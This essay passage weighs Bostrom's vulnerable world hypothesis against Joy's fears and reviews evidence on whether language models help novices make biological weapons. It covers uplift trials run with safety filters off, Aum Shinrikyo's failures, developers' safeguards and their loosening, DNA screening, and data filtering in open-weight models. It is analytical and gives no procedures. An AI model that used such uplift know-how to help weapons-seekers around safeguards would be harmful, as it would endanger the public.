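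### Why the number of people with access matters

Suppose *N* people can each use such a weapon, and each has the same independent probability *p* of doing so. Each person refrains with probability 1 − p, so all *N* refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one person attacks is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the probability *p* that any one person with access carries out an attack is one in ten million. The chance of at least one attack is then about 0.001 percent if 100 people have access, about 9.5 percent if a million do, and over 99.99 percent if 100 million do. The risk rises with the number of people even though no individual becomes more malicious.

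Real people do not decide independently. If a war or an ideology influenced many of them at once, attacks would cluster, making long quiet periods more likely and bad periods worse. In the extreme case, where a million people either all attack or all refrain, the chance of any attack is only one in ten million. Bostrom also expected the first attack to give other people the idea, and their imitation would add more attacks.

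The formula also treats *p* as known. Nobody has an exact figure for it, and the near certainty in the original example comes from assuming one. Suppose instead that *p* is equally likely to be two in ten million or zero. The average is still one in ten million, but the chance of an attack among 100 million people falls from over 99.99 percent to about 50 percent.

John Sotos, a physician in the California National Guard, added time to the formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. If each of *N* capable people has a probability *p* of ending civilization in a given year, civilization survives *y* years with probability (1 − p)^(Ny), and its median survival time is about 0.7/(Np) years. With 10,000 capable people and a *p* of one in ten million, the median is about 700 years, and the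 cumulative risk reaches 1 percent after about ten years.

To estimate *N* for biotechnology, Sotos searched a database of medical research for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he assumed that each of these people had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilization. Under that assumption, the median survival time was 3.8 years.

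With those inputs, the chance of surviving the roughly 11 years since the end of 2015 is only about 14 percent, so at least one input is probably much too high. *N* is the more likely one, because it should include only people who can both make the weapon and deliver it, and Sotos acknowledged that far fewer people than his count were actually engineering organisms. The model also assumes that every attack succeeds completely, so it excludes the possibility that a failed attempt frightens governments into taking precautions.

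Averages can also understate the risk. Sotos considered a case in which an attacker needs a billion dollars, which 2,755 people and families had at the time. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking each year, the median survival time is 251 years. If one of them instead has a 15 percent chance each year, it drops to 4.2 years.

### The other kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom called a world with easy nukes a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning that a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. He also described three kinds of vulnerability that do not depend on apocalyptic individuals:

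- **Type-2a, "safe first strike".** Powerful actors have reasons to use a devastating weapon. In the Cold War, missile submarines made it very hard to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped retaliation, and fear of the other side could have driven either one to attack.
- **Type-2b, "worse global warming".** A great many people each do a little damage because it pays them to. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary emissions might add up to 15 or 20°C of warming.
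- **Type-0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people set off the disaster by accident. In Bostrom's example, a physics experiment starts a reaction that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely, but calculations can be wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, expected about 6 megatons and got 15 because they had misjudged one isotope of lithium.

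KMD corresponds only to Type-1, and only loosely. KMD includes disasters too small to meet Bostrom's threshold, while Type-1 could include a ready-made device that its user does not understand at all.

Joy's other fears belong elsewhere in the scheme and call for different remedies. His example of a business venture that causes a disaster nobody foresaw is close to Type-0. It would be closer to Type-2a if competition had pushed the company into accepting a known risk. Moravec's robot industries resemble Type-2b, because each firm would gain by automating, but together they would leave people unable to afford what they need to live.

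Joy argued in 2000 that the power of mass destruction could pass to individuals, that nobody can take knowledge back, and that an arms race over GNR would be hard to stop. Bostrom added a threshold for devastation and a typology that applies to any technology. He also argued that the danger depends on how people govern the world as well as on what they invent, so a discovery that could be fatal under one political order could be manageable under another.

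The 2019 paper does not mention Joy in its text or references, so it provides no evidence that he influenced it. Joy and Bostrom both cited Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, and the general worry is older than either man. EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* identifies an early version in a 1945 speech on the atomic bomb that the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords.

### Four remedies beside Joy's one

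Bostrom listed four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, policing that stops attacks before they happen, and effective global governance. Joy's relinquishment belongs to the first, which Bostrom thought looked "exceedingly unpromising" in its general form. He counted ideas and institutions as technology, so halting all technological development would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He thought this was unrealistic, and he regarded permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe.

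Joy never asked for that much. Bostrom did support giving up particular lines of work, as Kurzweil had. One was laser enrichment of uranium, which could make nuclear power slightly cheaper but also make bomb material easier to produce.

Bostrom's broader proposal was differential technological development, which he traced to his earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002). It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that defenses arrive first or at least soon afterwards. The order can matter even if people will eventually invent everything they can. For instance, he would hesitate to advance machines that synthesize DNA but would promote the monitoring of disease outbreaks.

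Scientists sometimes say that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. Bostrom replied that a scientist whose work doesn't change when a discovery is made is wasting time and money. But he conceded that delaying a discovery doesn't help if attack permanently keeps its advantage over defense.

Bostrom expected little from changing people's motives. In the example with 100 million people, halving *p* still leaves a 99.3 percent chance of an attack. He suggested that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the overall Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, since nobody can tell in advance whether devastating civilization with a new weapon would take one attacker or thousands.

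The remaining options were policing and governance. On average, about ten of the 100 million people in the example would attack, so police would have to stop 99.9 percent of attempts to reduce the chance of a successful attack to 1 percent. The inspectors Joy proposed would have checked companies and cyberspace, but an attacker with a battery and some glass could work in a kitchen.

To show what sufficient policing might involve, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device around the neck, which he gave the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers. If the software flags something suspicious, an officer reviews the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

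If a single release of a germ could kill billions, surveillance inside one country would not be enough, because an attacker could work in another country whose government chose not to watch its citizens. Surveillance would also do little to stop a government that could safely launch a first strike. Bostrom therefore thought general protection would also require a global authority able to make states cooperate when the stakes were high enough. He suggested starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA.

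### Tyranny, defense and missing evidence

The most obvious objection to the Panopticon is that it would be very useful to a dictator. Bostrom agreed that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never lose power. He said almost nothing about how to weigh these dangers because people already know them well, and he claimed only to have found one reason for stronger policing and governance. He also thought it might be too late to start building such a system once a black ball had appeared, so he considered building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, which he admitted would be "turnkey totalitarianism".

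The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to catch. Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which repression produces more people who want to destroy civilization, and their existence justifies more repression.

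A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible. If surveillance doubled the number of people willing to attack, police would have to stop more than half of them to keep the danger from rising. Ćirković does not rule out the Panopticon if the world turns out to be unlucky enough to need it.

Defenses may also improve, as Brown and Duguid expected of society in general. Bostrom's account allows for this, since a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. Sotos doubted that biological defenses would keep up. Defenders would have to detect and identify a new disease, then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy before the disease took hold, while attackers could move on to another germ. His objection applies more to vaccines and drugs than to air filtration, which Bostrom wanted to promote and which can remove unidentified germs.

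It is also uncertain whether the urn contains a black ball. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming more destructive with guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He also worried that extreme cases make bad policy. A black ball could cause a sudden jump in destructiveness, so the lack of a trend does not refute Bostrom. But it weakens the case for accepting mass surveillance now, because surveillance would certainly cause harm and the invention it is meant to guard against might not exist.

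Ćirković instead proposes mapping possible technologies and how each depends on others, so that researchers could find the dangerous ones in advance and avoid them. This would help test the hypothesis and provide the list of technologies to relinquish that Joy never supplied. But Bostrom pointed out that assessing risks can spread dangerous information, and a detailed map of the most destructive technologies would be just as useful to someone who wanted to build one.

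## Whether knowledge is enough, and what AI changes

Joy wrote that "knowledge alone" would enable people to use GNR technologies, but an attacker needs at least four things: information, skill, materials and intent. Information is whatever a document can hold, such as a genome or a written procedure. Skill is the ability to make the procedure work. Materials include ingredients, equipment and somewhere to use them. Intent is the willingness to kill large numbers of people.

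The argument for KMD assumes that materials are easy to get and that, among enough people, somebody will have the intent. The remaining requirements are information and skill, and Joy's word "knowledge" covers both. This ambiguity matters because his argument works only if knowledge is both sufficient and easy to copy. Anyone can copy information, but it may be sufficient only when combined with skill, which usually passes slowly from one person to another.

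The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term "tacit knowledge" for the part of skill that people find hard to write down. If making biological weapons requires much of it, someone could have every relevant paper and still fail to make one.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars, scientifically trained members and access to the published literature. Its lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, had studied virology in graduate school. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* recounts that the cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near American bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament. The toxin was harmless, and nobody noticed the spraying. The cult then released anthrax over a neighborhood in 1993. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell, but no people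 were hurt.

Aum did better with chemistry. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed senior members of the cult for the report *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011). He said at the report's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). This poses a difficulty for Joy's argument, because the weapon that worked was one of the old NBC kind.

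Aum's case does not isolate the effect of skill, because the cult also had the wrong material. Genetic tests later matched its anthrax to a strain used in animal vaccines. Bleek's *CNS Issue Brief* concludes that repeated setbacks did not dissuade the cult, and a persistent group might eventually succeed with better advice.

Bleek counts only one other known attempt by a non-state actor to make and spread such weapons, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, although a later scientific review found the genetic evidence less conclusive than the FBI had suggested. If the FBI was right, the attacker who succeeded already had the skill, the materials and a laboratory. Neither case resembles an outsider working only from instructions, but two cases are very few.

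### How a model might supply skill

Unlike a paper, a language model can answer a reader's questions. It can explain an unfamiliar term, suggest why an experiment failed and adapt a plan to the equipment available. It may therefore supply some of what a beginner would otherwise learn from an experienced colleague. Since people can copy a model as easily as any other file, they could then copy part of the skill as well as the knowledge, a possibility missing from Joy's argument.

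How much tacit knowledge a model can supply depends on the kind. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak of the biosecurity organization SecureBio distinguish muscle memory, know-how spread across a team, and judgment that experts could write down but usually haven't. A model could plausibly help with unwritten judgment, but muscle memory takes practice. Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn basic hands-on techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years.

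They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering organisms. But most of these people learned from teachers in equipped laboratories. And if so many people have the basic skills and almost none attack anyone, something other than a lack of basic skills must be holding them back.

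### Tests on paper

In the first studies of uplift, participants made plans but did no laboratory work. In a 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the research organization RAND, small teams spent several weeks planning a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. OpenAI's study the same year randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to use the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Answers were more accurate with GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than current ones.

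The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, showed how quickly models were improving. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems, including details that experts know but textbooks tend to omit. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

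Models also help beginners answer such questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models scored 27.7 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5.1 percent for novices with only the internet. Across all the study's tasks, which were done entirely on computers, access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent.

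### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research organization, tested whether this help carries over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together modeled how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could search the internet, and 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the developers' safety filters off. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, for about the last two weeks, GPT-5.

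The main measure was completion of all three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) achieved. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, and a larger share of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and more than a doubling.

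So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the central tasks. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. The work was also harder than they expected, even though Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials.

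### Why high scores did not bring success

The novices in the trial could use o3, the model that had outscored most virologists. Part of the explanation is that experts write benchmark questions precisely and include the relevant facts, while a beginner may not know which facts matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped them.

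Small errors also compound in laboratory work. Someone who gets each of 20 steps right 90 percent of the time will complete all 20 on a first attempt only about 12 percent of the time. The results of each step can be hard to interpret, too. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, notes that existing tests rely on images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday experiments.

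Some participants failed because they used the wrong materials or an unsuitable method, not because they lacked manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), from SecureBio and RAND, reexamined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for one task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12, or 21 percent, succeeded. But many had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate was 41 percent.

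A model could have chosen the materials on a computer, but the models of mid-2025 often gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore show more uplift. The uplift might still be modest, because 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices failed anyway, and some of those who received bad advice would presumably have failed at the bench even with good advice.

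### Newer models

Anthropic judged in September 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model fell short of the company's next threshold, replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The company, which had to decide how to release the model, was judging what the model could do, so its conclusion does not contradict a trial of what beginners achieved with older models.

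The next version, Mythos 5.2, helped expert teams with a scenario involving viruses that infect only bacteria. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's results. Thirteen of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at searching literature and analyzing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the higher threshold but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have counted as crossing it.

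### What still holds attackers back

Sceptics can accept all these results and still doubt that AI makes biological attacks likely. After Aum's attacks, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. No terrorist group has since caused mass deaths with a biological weapon. Very few people seem to have both the skill to make one and the desire to use it, and a model that helps with skill does not make the materials easier to get.

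A simple calculation shows how these barriers combine. Suppose that, among people who want to start a pandemic, one in ten could get the materials, one in a hundred has the skill, and the two are independent. Then one in a thousand could go ahead. If an AI model tripled the number with the skill, that would rise to three in a thousand. If it gave everyone the skill, nine out of ten would still lack the materials, but the share able to act would be one in ten, a hundred times what it was at the start.

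The effect also depends on who gets the help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, finds that lone actors gain mainly information and troubleshooting but still lack expertise and the means to do the physical work. Organized groups can do more with the same advice because they can pool their skills and equipment. Insiders are a separate problem because they may already have authorized access. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. If the suspicion was correct, these were not beginners, and trials of beginners would be poor evidence about them.

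People who worry about AI reply that the evidence always lags. Active Site ran its trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. This is a good reason to distrust the trial as a guide to today's risk, but a weaker reason to expect the remaining barriers to fall, because better answers from a model do not in themselves give anyone a laboratory or a motive.

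### Safeguards and DNA orders

Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 without proof that their models would enable an attack. Anthropic did so in May with Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent. Both companies tightened security and used automated monitors to detect and block dangerous exchanges.

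Relinquishment would have meant not building the capability, whereas Anthropic builds it and restricts who can use it. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial research can apply for Mythos.

Deciding which requests to block raises Kurzweil's problem of granularity again. In August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests blocked by Claude Fable 5 by about 85 percent, because the safeguards had been stopping harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company still barred areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same work can serve medicine or weapons.

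Screening DNA orders controls access to materials instead. Laboratories commonly buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can check both the sequence and the customer before filling an order. By 2030, the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of providers to screen orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

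If exactly 80 percent of providers screened orders and 90 percent of those recognized a dangerous one, an attacker who picked a provider at random would be caught 72 percent of the time. An attacker who knew which providers did not screen could avoid being caught by ordering from one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies that leave attackers unsure which providers might let an order through. Screening does not require anyone to give up knowledge, and it creates a bottleneck like the one uranium provided for nuclear weapons. Knowledge alone is not enough as long as an attacker needs a supplier. Benchtop machines that make DNA could weaken this check, so the goals also cover companies that sell them.

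### A model nobody can recall

Anthropic can change its safeguards or close an account, but the developer of an open-weight model loses that control once people have downloaded it. Such models are a good test of Joy's claim that nobody can withdraw an idea once it has spread. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. Moonshot could not rely on monitoring every user, so it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training.

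*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without filtering solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version solved 81 percent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent. Filtering removed less than a fifth of the gain over Kimi K3, probably because a model that is very good at programming can work out much of what was filtered out. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7 percent, so anyone who wanted more hacking ability could use that instead.

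Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data is a form of fine-grained relinquishment. It has the weakness that More identified in 2000, since a careful developer's restraint does not bind its rivals. Filtering might work better in biology, where a model's general ability is less help in working out the facts. O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that small models trained without dangerous biology resisted extensive attempts to teach them the subject afterwards. But the models could still use such information when somebody included it in a question, and the filtered papers were still available in libraries and online.

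Open weights support Joy's point that ideas can't be taken back once they are out, but someone who can copy a model may not be able to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, which would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. That is far more than a home computer has, although people can rent suitable machines.

### The withheld cryptographic findings

Cryptography fits Joy's idea that knowledge alone is enough better than biology does, because someone who knows how to break a code may need only a computer. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery. Breaking encryption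 would not in itself be mass destruction, but the decision about publication was much like the one over the 1918 influenza genome, and this time the researchers did roughly what Kurzweil and Joy had wanted.

The companies did not endorse giving up the research. They argued that testing models early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their own experience supports her view, since two laboratories found weaknesses independently. Secrecy can still be useful if it lasts long enough for a defense to spread. In this case, newer standards based on different mathematics already provide the defense, and both companies plan to finish moving their systems to them in the first half of 2027.

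Even without details, announcing that a weakness exists helps attackers a little, because they learn that a search is likely to succeed. But Anthropic and OpenAI needed other organizations to replace cryptography that still appeared to work, so they disclosed that the weaknesses exist without explaining how to find them.
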